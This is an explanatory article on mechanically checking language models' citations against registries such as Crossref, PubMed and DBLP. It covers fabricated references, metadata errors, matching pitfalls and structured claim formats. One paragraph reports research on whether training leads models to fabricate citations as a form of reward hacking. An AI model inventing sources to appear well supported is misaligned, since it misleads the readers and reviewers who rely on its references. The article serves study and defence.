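# Checking a language model's factual claims against authoritative registries

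## Claims, registries and what a match can prove

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Most of what they write needs a knowledgeable person to judge it, but a program can check a few kinds of claim against an authoritative list that some organisation already keeps, such as a list of published papers, court cases or software packages. References to scientific papers are the clearest case, and a pressing one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025 alone.

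Suppose a model writes that chemists can show a large collection of molecules in one compact picture, and cites Peter Ertl and Bernhard Rohde, "The Molecule Cloud - compact visualization of large collections of molecules", *Journal of Cheminformatics*, DOI 10.1186/1758-2946-4-12. An *existence check* determines whether the paper exists, a *field check* whether the authors, title, journal and DOI are right, and a *support check* whether the paper says what the model cites it for.

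The three questions can have different answers. If a model replaces Rohde with another name, the paper still exists, but the reference is wrong. If the model gets the reference right but claims that the picture predicts which molecules are toxic, every bibliographic detail still matches the publisher's entry, because the entry describes the paper and not the sentence that cites it. A person or program has to read the paper to determine whether it supports the claim.

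Models often cite real papers with incorrect details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the five tested models released that year, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference and only 31.8% contained one with every compared field correct. About a third of responses fell into neither group. When the paper did exist, the journal and year were mostly right, but models kept the true first author and made up the others.

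It is safer to distinguish a *fabricated reference*, which points to a work that does not exist, from a *metadata error*, which is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. Researchers use "hallucinated citation" for both, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, applies the phrase to any reference that no authoritative source matches on all the essential fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year). By that definition, a real paper cited with the wrong year counts as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues count only references whose titles do not exist.

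Distinguishing a fabricated reference from a metadata error still takes some judgement. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found nine *chimeric* references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct number on the preprint server arXiv, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter counts this as a fabrication. Another entry gives the correct arXiv number of a paper on power-grid faults, but with a different title and the wrong initials. İlter counts this as a metadata error because it still points to an identifiable work. Another auditor could easily have classified either entry differently.

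Models invent references partly because they have not memorized the real ones. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's computer science references were more accurate for works with more citations, and that recall became nearly word-perfect above roughly 1,000 citations. The experiment did not let the model answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary training and grading have much the same effect, because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

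Training may also reward models for looking well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and please users. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with the further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but reduced it in three of the four base models. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking, because a model that simply obeyed the instruction to cite something would behave the same way.

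### Registries, records and identifiers

A *registry* is a maintained list that others treat as the authority on which things of a particular kind exist. Each entry, or *record*, describes one of those things in *fields* such as title, authors, year and venue. An *identifier* is a code that a registry assigns to one record.

The best-known identifier for papers is the DOI. It consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, and *resolving* it means looking up the string and going to whatever it points to (DOI Foundation, *The Identifier*). Several agencies register DOIs. One of the largest is Crossref, a membership organisation for publishers. Its yearly data release contains nearly 180 million records, most of them from its more than 24,000 members (Crossref, *2026 public data file now available*, 2026). The members who publish a work deposit its record themselves (Crossref, *REST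 API*), which gives the records their authority, since a publisher is in a good position to know what it has published.

*Crossref API in Python*, by Fernandez, Scalfani and Moen, uses the Ertl and Rohde DOI as its worked example. A few lines of code send the DOI to Crossref, which returns a success code and a structured record containing the journal title, the article title, the two authors' names and the paper's reference list. A program can compare these with what the model wrote, field by field. They agree, so the reference passes the existence check and the field check.

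The match proves that a publisher registered a work with this title and these authors under this DOI. Checking only that the DOI resolves would prove much less. Among 41 real works that İlter found with a faulty identifier, 30 had one that resolved to a different work. The Self-Refine chimera also passes a resolution test. Fernandez and colleagues warn that the quality of Crossref's metadata varies considerably between publishers and even between journals. İlter found one reference that attributed a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently because an automatically harvested record had picked up the illustrator's credit.

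Often the program has no usable identifier. Models get the DOI wrong more often than any other field and the title right most often, according to earlier work reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). Without a usable identifier, the program has to find the record from its description. Crossref's *Metadata matching 101* compares this *matching* to what a person does with a citation and a search engine: paste in the title, skim the results, open a promising one and check whether the details agree. Computer scientists also call it entity resolution or record linkage.

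References suit registry checks better than almost any other factual claim. A scholarly paper either exists or doesn't, whereas many claims are true only roughly or under one reading. The databases are large, and Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of the references in their audit at the first automated attempt. Each reference also has several fields, so a program can catch a wrong author even when the title is right. The same researchers point out that factual claims in policy memos and clinical notes have no comparable index. The answer is less clear for blog posts, software and model documentation, which people cite but no bibliographic registry sets out to list.

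### Absent, or not checked

A lookup may return nothing because the reference is fabricated, but also because the registry does not list the work or the program received a garbled title. The lookup may also not have finished, in which case the empty result provides no information about the reference.

Crossref, for example, advises against a query that a careful programmer might write, one that asks for the exact author, publication date, journal and title all at once. Such a query takes so much computation that it may time out, and if it doesn't, it will probably miss the record anyway. A timeout means "could not be checked", but an empty result looks exactly like "checked and absent", even though the record may exist.

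The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, counted failed lookups as hallucinations and reported that 17.0% of the citations led nowhere. It read the references from PDF files, where the space after a DOI sometimes disappears, so its search pattern included the following text in the DOI and the lookup failed. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. For the second version, İlter used the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms, 652 resolved to the cited work and none was fabricated.

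The corrected audit labels a reference "not found" only if every lookup finished and no record had a title even half similar to the cited one. If a lookup failed and nothing else determined the result, the audit labels the reference "not checked". It puts web pages, software and datasets in a separate category.

Even a genuine "not found" is weak evidence that a reference was fabricated. In İlter's second round of searching, which covered the doubtful cases, the program could not find 138 references. A manual check found that seven were fabricated, 56 were real papers, and 57 were blog posts, model documentation, theses and similar material. Most of the rest were damaged entries for real works. No second person checked these verdicts, so the exact counts may be wrong, but fabrication would be the usual explanation only if a great many of the verdicts were mistaken.

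### Two sets of names for the same errors

"False positive" and "false negative" refer to opposite mistakes in matching and in citation checking, which can confuse anyone who reads about both. A false positive is a report of something that isn't there. For people who build matchers, who are looking for links, that means a wrong link, but for people who build citation checkers, who are looking for fabrications, it means a real citation reported as fabricated.

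Crossref, writing about matchers, calls a wrong link a false positive and a link that the program failed to make a false negative. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, who tested five checkers, call it a false positive when a tool flags a real reference and a false negative when it misses a bad one. Once a checker reads "no record found" as "fabricated", the names swap over:

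| What happens | The matcher's error | The checker's error |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is in the registry, but the program fails to find it | Missed match ("false negative") | False alarm ("false positive") |
| The paper does not exist, but the program links the reference to a similar record | False match ("false positive") | Missed fabrication ("false negative") |

Zhao and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They describe real but obscure sources that look fabricated as a "false positive" challenge in the introduction, but call real titles that failed to match "false negatives" in the methods section. Neither use is wrong, but the plain terms in the table (missed match, false match, false alarm) are easier to follow.

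The swap also reverses which mistake does more harm. Crossref wants to add links to its database, so a missing link does little harm, while a wrong one adds an error to the data. For matching without human review, Crossref's *How good is your matching?* therefore recommends prioritizing precision, the share of the links made that are correct, which in practice means stricter matching. In a citation checker, each link the same strict matcher fails to make may lead to an accusation against an honest author. A looser matcher would start to let through invented papers with familiar-sounding titles.

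One combination does not fit the table. If the program links a real reference to the wrong record, the existence check gives the right answer by luck, but the field check compares the reference with a different paper. The program then tells the author that the names and year are wrong, even though the reference was correct.

### What makes a check mechanical

A check is *mechanical* if a fixed program gives the same verdict on the same evidence. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a fairly pure example. The tool extracts the references from a PDF, uses a small trained model to pick out each title, and compares the title letter by letter with those in stored copies of three databases. A reference passes if the similarity is at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. The tool runs offline on a laptop and uses no generative AI, partly because some conferences restrict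 generative AI in peer review and partly so that others can reproduce the result.

The phrase "the same evidence" matters in that definition because registries grow, and online services fail or refuse requests. A program that queries them live can therefore return different verdicts on different days, even if its code hasn't changed. İlter stored every response for this reason, so anyone can rerun the audit on what the program received.

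A mechanical check can still be wrong. The pattern that matched text after a DOI as part of the DOI was mechanical, and it made the same mistake every time. But when a rule is fixed, someone can find the fault by reading the rule.

Many checkers use a language model to judge cases that fixed rules can't settle. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which starts with rules that ignore differences such as capital letters, punctuation and known journal abbreviations. If a record then agrees with the reference on every field given, the program accepts the reference and stops. Otherwise a language model examines the remaining differences and decides whether, for example, two author names differ only by an initial or really conflict. Other models then give the verdict, which may be that the case remains unresolved. This handles untidy references that fixed rules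 can't, but the verdict depends partly on a model that can be wrong. Naboulsi used a language model with web search as the judge and found that its searching got worse during the study, so it failed to confirm real works.

Checks that are easy to run and repeat matter for *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Researchers look for ways to give part of the checking to programs or other AI systems, so that people with limited attention can still keep the systems under control.

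## Getting the model to write claims that a program can check

A checker that works from finished text has to extract the references first, and it can make mistakes doing so. In the first version of İlter's audit, faulty extraction accounted for 149 of 154 "broken links". Anyone who controls the model's output format can avoid most of these mistakes by asking for the output in labelled parts.

In running text, the claim about molecules and its source might look like this:

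> Chemists can show a large collection of molecules in one compact picture (Ertl and Rohde, The Molecule Cloud, J. Cheminform. 2012, 4:12).

The same content as a structured claim record:

```
claim:        Chemists can show a large collection of molecules
              in one compact picture.
source_type:  journal article
authors:      [Peter Ertl; Bernhard Rohde]
title:        The Molecule Cloud - compact visualization of
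              large collections of molecules
journal:      Journal of Cheminformatics
year:         2012
doi:          10.1186/1758-2946-4-12
status:       source found
```

To parse the prose version, a program has to guess where the title ends and what "4:12" means. In the record, every field has a type. The year is a four-digit number, the authors form a list, and the DOI begins with "10." and contains a slash, so the program can reject a malformed value and request a new one. Many scientists already keep their references in BibTeX, a plain-text format with named fields that typesetting software uses to build the reference list.

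Models rarely have trouble writing references in the required format. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models supplied references for 63,944 passages that needed them, and only 0.8% to 5.8% of the output was malformed. Depending on the model, 39.5% to 81.9% of the references matched a record in Dimensions, a large bibliographic database. Because the matching could have missed real works, the researchers had a stronger model search the web for 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. It found that 79% of GPT-5.1's titles and 97% of Claude-3.5-Haiku's were either fabricated or inaccurate titles for real works.

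Complete records are no more trustworthy than incomplete ones. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) asked four models for batches of 20 real references, with valid DOIs, on research in particular countries. The models had to answer in tab-separated columns, and they filled in nearly every column. For India and Bangladesh, more than 80% of the DOIs failed when checked against Crossref.

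Typed fields also restrict which claims the model can write. "Most chemists prefer this method" has no title or year to enter, and neither does a colleague's remark in conversation. If the form has no place for such a claim, the model will either drop it or put it in a field where it doesn't belong. A designer can add a source type called "other", with a free-text description, and have the program report those claims as unchecked.

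### Asking for more than the lookup needs

The program needs the model to supply the title, authors, journal and year as well as the DOI, so that it can compare them with the Crossref record for that DOI. If the model supplies only a DOI, and the DOI leads to a paper about soil bacteria, the program can't detect that the citation should have been to a paper about molecules.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One cites "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", by five named authors, as arXiv:2107.13586. That identifier is valid but belongs to a paper with a different title and authors. A reviewer who clicks the link sees a working arXiv page and may look no further. A mismatched identifier was the main fault in only four of the references, but all 100 had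 more than one fault, so checking a second or third field gives a program a good chance of detecting the fabrication. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a checker in which a second language model reviews the verdict when an identifier leads to a record whose title is unlike the cited one.

The extra fields also help distinguish a wrong number from an invented work. Maxim Topaz and colleagues relied on this in an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 97.1 million references with numbers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. According to Practical Neurology, they counted a wrong number as a reference error if the cited work turned up in some database, and as a fabrication if it turned up nowhere. They found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers.

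A program can check whether some citation details match the identifier without looking anything up. The first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month, so 2107.13586 should date from July 2021. In the Ertl and Rohde DOI, "1758-2946" is the journal's serial number (ISSN) and "4" is the volume, but this is only that publisher's convention, and other DOIs contain nothing readable.

Each additional field in a reference is another place the model can make an error, even when the work exists. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 references by hand. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained an error. The model got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong about twice as often as the title or the authors. It makes sense to ask the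 model for the fields that identify a work and to take the page numbers from the registry.

### What a working identifier proves

If a program checks only that the identifier resolves, how much this proves depends on what share of the possible codes are already assigned.

A large share of possible PubMed numbers are already in use. The University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)* explains that the database gives each new entry the next number in sequence. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, allows up to eight digits, and LIMSWiki's *PubMed* puts the database at more than 40 million records, so about 40% of all possible numbers have a record. The used numbers run from the low end with almost no gaps, so a model imitating the PubMed numbers it has seen will usually produce one that has a record. arXiv also numbers its papers in order, starting again each month.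 Since 2107.13586 exists, nearly every number from 2107.00001 up to that one should lead to a paper.

By comparison, almost none of the possible DOIs are registered, because a suffix can have any length. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits allow 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. Even if all of Crossref's nearly 180 million records shared one prefix and had eight-character suffixes, a random suffix of that length would resolve about once in 16,000 tries.

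Models follow publishers' patterns when they invent DOIs, and within a pattern the assigned numbers may be as close together as PubMed's. Changing the last digits of 10.1186/1758-2946-4-12 from 12 to 11 probably gives the DOI of another article in the same volume. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o attached 33 DOIs to fabricated references, of which 21 resolved to unrelated papers and 12 failed to resolve.

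As an example, suppose a check that only tests whether an identifier exists is run on 100 correct identifiers, all of which resolve, and 100 invented ones. The 95 for PubMed is an assumption, and the 64 comes from those 33 DOIs by a single model, so neither is precise.

| Kind of identifier | Invented ones that resolve, out of 100 | Correct ones among all that resolve |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed number within the used range | about 95 | 51% |
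| DOI that follows a publisher's pattern | 64 | 61% |
| DOI with eight random characters | fewer than 0.01 | more than 99.9% |

Before the check, half of the identifiers were right. A PubMed number that resolves therefore gives the program almost no information, and a plausible-looking DOI gives it little more. A DOI that fails is better evidence, but only that the DOI is wrong. The reference may still be real, since 51 of the 135 real references that came with a DOI in the same study had a faulty one.

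The difference mostly disappears once the program also compares titles. A full number space then even has an advantage, because a wrong PubMed number usually returns a different paper, whose title plainly doesn't match the reference. A wrong DOI often returns a different paper too, but it is more likely to return nothing, which can also mean that the lookup failed.

Requiring an identifier is meant to keep out fabricated references, but it also excludes real works that lack one. The *Lancet* audit left out 23% of its references because they had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The requirement can fall more heavily on research from poorer countries. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* cites a finding that 45% of references in a Kenyan eye-health journal had no DOI, and describes an AI system,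 WildfireGPT, whose filters discard references without one. Making the identifier optional, with the title and authors as a fallback, avoids these exclusions but makes the search harder.

### Check digits

Some identifiers include a digit calculated from the others, so a program can catch many errors before it contacts any registry. In a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, the digits multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 must add up to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the total is 100, so the ISBN is well formed. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the total 103, so the program would reject the ISBN.

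The rule catches any error in one digit and most swaps of neighbouring digits, but it misses a swap when the two digits differ by 5. Swapping the 6 and the 1 near the end of this ISBN gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which passes because its total is 90. ORCID, which gives each researcher a 16-character identifier, uses a scheme based on remainders after division by 11. That scheme catches any error in one digit and every swap of unequal neighbours.

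Check digits guard against typing mistakes, which change one or two characters of a correct number. If a model invents the whole number at random, about one ISBN in ten and one ORCID in eleven will pass. An invented number will always pass if the model calculates its check digit correctly, and so will the genuine ISBN of the wrong book. DOIs, PubMed numbers and arXiv numbers have no check digit. The Ertl and Rohde DOI does contain an ISSN, whose check digit, the final 6, is correct.

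The check takes almost no computation. Comparing the ISBN with a registry is harder because publishers give the hardback, paperback and e-book separate numbers. A correct reference can easily have a different ISBN from the record the program finds.

### Leaving the details to the program

So far the model has written every field itself. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, shows that giving the model a search engine improves the result less than one might expect. They chose 931 papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, in three groups: highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, papers in the bottom quarter of citations for their venue, and papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the models to have learned.

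GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each received the title and first author of every paper and had to return a BibTeX entry for it, with web search on. They produced 2,793 entries of nine fields each. Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the applicable fields by comparing them with database records. A language model judged the rest, and it agreed with a human annotator on 80.4% of a sample of them.

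The models got 83.6% of the fields right. Because the errors were spread across many entries, only 50.9% of entries were right throughout.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 91.1% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
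| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| All fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Author names were scored leniently, since only the first author's surname had to match. When every surname had to match, accuracy fell to 79.6%. Titles were scored strictly, with small differences in wording or formatting counted as errors, even though the model had received the title in the question. Overall, Gemini got 88.9% of fields right, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude 80.4%. Most of the gap comes from the recent papers, where Gemini got 83.4% and the other two got below 60%.

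The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a lack of searching doesn't explain their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory. One of Gemini's entries is consistent with this: it gave a nine-page conference paper the right length but the wrong page numbers, 539–547 instead of 548–556. The explanation is still an inference, because the vendors' search tools don't show where each field came from.

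If the model is likely to make mistakes when copying a record, a program can copy it instead. Szeider built a tool that does this for DBLP, a bibliography of more than six million computer science publications, and describes it in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). The model searches DBLP through the tool, reads the results and gives the key of the record to cite. The tool then fetches the entry from DBLP, changes only the label the manuscript uses to cite it, and writes it to a file without passing the text through the model. The current version, described on the PyPI page for *mcp-dblp*, searches a local copy of DBLP that the user can update monthly.

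Szeider tested the tool with deliberately vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and ran the experiment three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With web search alone, 28.2% of entries were perfect. In some of the others, the model "corrected" an unfamiliar name, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. When the model could search DBLP but still wrote the entry itself, 47.1% were perfect, and most of the failures were missing DOIs, volumes or page numbers. When the tool wrote the entry, 82.7% were perfect.

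The correct answers in this test also came from DBLP, so an entry could hardly be wrong once the model had picked the right record. The remaining errors came from choosing the wrong paper, which the tool reduced only slightly, from 18.6% of cases with web search alone to 15.7%.

Those wrong choices are harder to catch than ordinary errors because the method removes the redundancy that the earlier checks depend on. When the program has copied every detail from a record, a field check compares the record with itself and always passes. To keep the check meaningful, the program can have the model write down what it is looking for before it searches, then compare that with the record the model picks. The program can also refuse any key that did not come from a search in the same session, which stops the model from supplying one from memory. Neither measure helps with mistakes in the registry,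 such as the illustrator listed as the author of a *Nature* feature, and the program now copies those mistakes into the reference list.

A model can return a real record that is very plausible but wrong. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 had to find a paper on relapse after a kidney operation. It returned a different paper on the same operation, by the same first author and from the same year, but in another journal. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that comparing author, venue and year is enough to expose such a substitution. In their example, only the venue differs among those three fields, though comparing titles would also have exposed the error.

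As its own remedy, the paper introduces clibib, a small program that takes an identifier, a web address or a title and fetches the matching record through the server used by the reference manager Zotero, with Crossref as a fallback. The model still writes the final entry. In one arrangement, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched. Their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3% of fields, but they also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. In the second arrangement, clibib fetched the record after the model had finished its draft, and the model only had to reconcile the two entries. Accuracy across all three models rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of correct fields.

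The paper attributes the improvement to separating search from revision. That may be right, but the comparison isn't a fair test, because clibib started from the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own data in the second arrangement, while the model had to find one itself in the first. Someone who knows only a title and an author would probably gain less than eight points.

The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the study built its answer key largely with clibib. The gain was slightly larger, at 9.8 points, in the three fields where the researchers also consulted DBLP or PubMed, which is somewhat reassuring. But DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers in the original sample, so most of those had no second source.

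Tools that look up bibliographic details are now easy to add to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Scholar Sidekick* (2026) lists one, added in August 2026, that turns DOIs, PubMed numbers, arXiv numbers and ISBNs into formatted references. The same division of labour works for other kinds of facts, for example when a program fills in a figure from a statistical database.

### An answer for when there is no source

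If a form requires a source for every claim, a model that can't find one has no honest way to fill it in. Many of the prompts in these experiments had a similar requirement. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 20 references per review. It fabricated 6% of the references for depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, two disorders that researchers have studied far less. The quota can't fully explain the fabrications, though, because GPT-4o gave more than the required 20 references in five of the six reviews.

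The claim record therefore needs a permitted value for "no source found", and each field needs one for "unknown". An empty field does much less damage than an invented one. When GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib, they repaired 49.2% of the fields they had left out but only 18.1% of those they had fabricated, because a search based on invented details tends to find the wrong paper. In the BibTeX study, where the models were not told which fields to include, omissions outnumbered fabrications by more than five to one. GPT-4o, by contrast, put a DOI on 33 of its 35 fabricated references. None of these studies tested the same model with both compulsory and optional fields, so it is plausible but unproven that optional fields reduce fabrication.

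The drawback is that some claims end up with no source, and a writer has to delete them or mark them as unsupported. A model may also stop searching too early, depending on how its training rewards abstaining. The program can partly prevent this by accepting "no source found" only if its log shows a completed search.

A model may give a wrong answer even when it is allowed to give none. In Szeider's test where the tool wrote the entries, the model returned no paper in only 1.6% of cases and the wrong paper about ten times as often. Some of the descriptions, such as "Chaki ieee25", can fit several DBLP records, so the form also needs the answer "several records fit". The program can then show the candidates to the person who knows which paper they meant.

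## Choosing registries and allowing for what they lack

A search that finds nothing is informative only if the registry covers the kind of item the program is looking for. PubMed lists few papers about computer networks, so a checker that searched only there would report most papers in that field as missing. The registries that checkers commonly use differ in who enters the records, what they leave out and how freely a program can query them.

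| Registry | Who enters the records | What it tends to miss | When new works appear | Automated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI system | Registration agencies, including Crossref and DataCite | Works without a DOI | On registration | Open, but by DOI only |
| Crossref | Publishers | Many theses, older works and regional journals | When the publisher deposits them | Free, but slow queries can time out |
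| DataCite | Universities, data archives and repositories | Most journal articles | When the repository deposits them | Free |
| PubMed | NLM, mostly from publishers' files | Other fields, most books and theses | Daily | Free, with a limit per second |
| arXiv | Authors, screened by moderators | Anything the authors didn't upload | On weekdays | Free, but slow |
| DBLP | An editorial team | Fields outside computer science | When the team adds an issue or proceedings | Full copy to download; live queries may fail |
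| OpenAlex | A program that merges Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and others | What its sources lack | After its sources | Free within limits |
| Semantic Scholar | A program that collects papers from publishers and the web | More outside computer science and biomedicine | After collection | Free within limits |
| Google Scholar | A program that crawls the web | Least of all, but it lists some works that don't exist | Several times a week | No official interface; blocks programs |

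A program can use the DOI system only to check whether a particular DOI exists, but the system covers every agency that registers DOIs, while Crossref's lookup does not. The DOIs that arXiv gives its papers, which start with 10.48550, come from DataCite, so a program that looks one up in Crossref may find nothing even though the paper exists. İlter avoided this problem by resolving every DOI through the DOI system and searching Crossref and OpenAlex only for references that remained unconfirmed.

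### How much the registries cover

Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, compared five databases' coverage of documents from 2008 to 2017, using Elsevier's commercial index Scopus as the baseline. Crossref had 35 million documents and Scopus 27 million, with 21 million in both, so Crossref seemed to lack 22% of what Scopus had. Some of that gap came from missed matches. The researchers searched by hand for counterparts to 120 unmatched documents, drawn from all the comparisons, and found eight.

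Almost every Scopus document with more than 25 citations was also in the other databases, but only about 40% of non-English Scopus documents were in Dimensions, which took much of its data from Crossref. These gaps make checking harder because models also make more mistakes about little-cited work. A reference to an obscure paper is more likely than most to be invented, but if the paper is real, the registry is also more likely to lack it.

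These figures are out of date. The Crossref data dates from August 2018, and Microsoft Academic, the largest of the five databases, has since closed. OpenAlex began as its replacement.

Recent audits measure how many of the references in actual papers the registries contain, which is more useful to a checker. Zhao and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found no match for 4.9% of references. Removing references that did not look academic cut that share to 2.33%, and cleaning up badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%. Some of the remainder was fabricated, so the two indexes together probably lack very little of the academic work that people cite. This gap is much smaller than the one Visser and colleagues found, partly because Zhao and colleagues combined two indexes and partly because a much-cited paper counts every time someone cites it.

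Even small gaps in registry coverage can matter when fabrication is rare. İlter's program automatically confirmed 93.1% of 9,281 references using the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex. A manual review of the rest found 13 fabrications and 19 real works that none of the queried indexes listed. Even with perfect matching, a program that treated absence from those indexes as proof of fabrication would have flagged more real works than fabricated ones.

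### Combining registries

Suppose two registries each miss 10% of real papers, and a program looks up 1,000 references to real papers in both. If the gaps are independent, so that a paper missing from one is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other, both registries miss 10% of 10%, or 10 papers. If the gaps overlap, both miss more. The number of false alarms depends on the overlap and on the rule:

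| How the gaps relate | Missing from both | "Flag if any source lacks it" | "Flag only if all lack it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 190 false alarms | 10 false alarms |
| Half shared | 50 | 150 false alarms | 50 false alarms |
| Identical | 100 | 100 false alarms | 100 false alarms |

Under the "any" rule, adding a registry can only increase false alarms, and the increase is largest when the new registry covers different material, which is normally the reason for adding it. HALLMARK, a benchmark for citation checkers, measures the harm this rule does.

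The "all" rule also has a drawback. Suppose each of two registries wrongly appears to contain 5 of every 100 fabricated references, because the program accepts a similar title or the registry has a false entry. If those mistakes are independent, the "all" rule lets through about 10 of the 100, and the "any" rule lets through almost none. Under the "all" rule, each extra registry gives a fabrication another chance to pass. The "all" rule is still the better default for a program whose flags may lead to an accusation, provided that every registry in the set has few false entries.

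The gaps are far from independent. OpenAlex takes many of its records from Crossref, so a paper that Crossref lacks is more likely than usual to be missing from OpenAlex as well. Visser and colleagues found that Crossref and Dimensions largely covered the same documents because Dimensions also takes records from Crossref. A second registry helps most if its records come from a different source. Good choices are arXiv or DBLP for a computer science paper and DataCite for a dataset or thesis. It also helps to search outside the obvious field. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* used only biomedical passages, but its searches of OpenAlex recovered 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature.

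*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a checker that searches Crossref first, then adds Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or some detail disagrees. If all three databases list at least two of the same authors, the score rises by 10 points. That bonus is generous, since two databases may agree only because one copied the other.

The published algorithm also labels an author "potentially fabricated" unless all three databases list that person. This applies the "any source lacks it" rule to names, so one incomplete record is enough to make a real coauthor look invented. Abbonato's text describes a milder version, which flags authors as suspect if they appear in only one database.

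Both rules depend on every registry answering. DBLP refused İlter's automated queries, and arXiv's title search stopped partway through the second round, so the program searched only OpenAlex for the later references. It could therefore label two references in the same audit "not found" after searching more registries for one than for the other. A checker should record which registries it reached for each reference.

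A local copy avoids refused queries, and Zhao and colleagues searched one built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. But a copy starts going out of date as soon as it is downloaded. A checker using Crossref's yearly file could report a genuine paper from last month as missing, and researchers in fast-moving fields often cite the newest papers. It makes sense to search the copy first and send only the unmatched references to the live services.

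### Errors in the records

A registry can list the right work and still have the wrong details. Crossref warns that no real dataset is fully accurate, complete and current. The record that apparently misidentifies an illustrator as the author of a *Nature* feature is one example. Because databases copy from each other, a second registry may contain the same mistake. When a reference disagrees with a record about one author, the program should report a disagreement and show both versions. The publisher's page or the first page of the paper can usually settle it.

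Sometimes the publisher supplies an identifier that has never worked. The digital library of the ACM, a large computing society, displays codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but nobody has registered them. İlter found two such codes among 41 real works with faulty identifiers. The people who cited those works had copied the codes from the library. A program should therefore recognise this prefix and search by title instead of treating the failed lookup as suspicious.

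Papers with several versions cause a more common kind of disagreement. A preprint may appear in December and the conference paper the following summer, with a new title and a later year, and a reference to either is correct. arXiv's query service returns only a paper's latest title, so İlter also compared each reference with the title of the first version. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar sometimes shows the wrong year because it merges the preprint with the published paper. A field check should therefore collect the known versions and accept a reference that matches any one of them.

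Some registry data comes from software rather than from people who know the work. Publishers deposit reference lists with Crossref, but Tkaczyk reports in *Everything you wish you didn’t have to know about metadata matching* that Crossref's own matching program inserted the DOIs for 41% of the citations in them. With that many automated matches, a few are wrong. A checker that finds a DOI in another paper's reference list may be relying on the program's match rather than on a DOI the publisher supplied.

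Crossref also contains records that aren't papers. In a sample of 30 documents that were in Crossref but not in Scopus, Visser and colleagues found two lists of editorial board members and a piece of a book's front matter.

### Dead links and invented links

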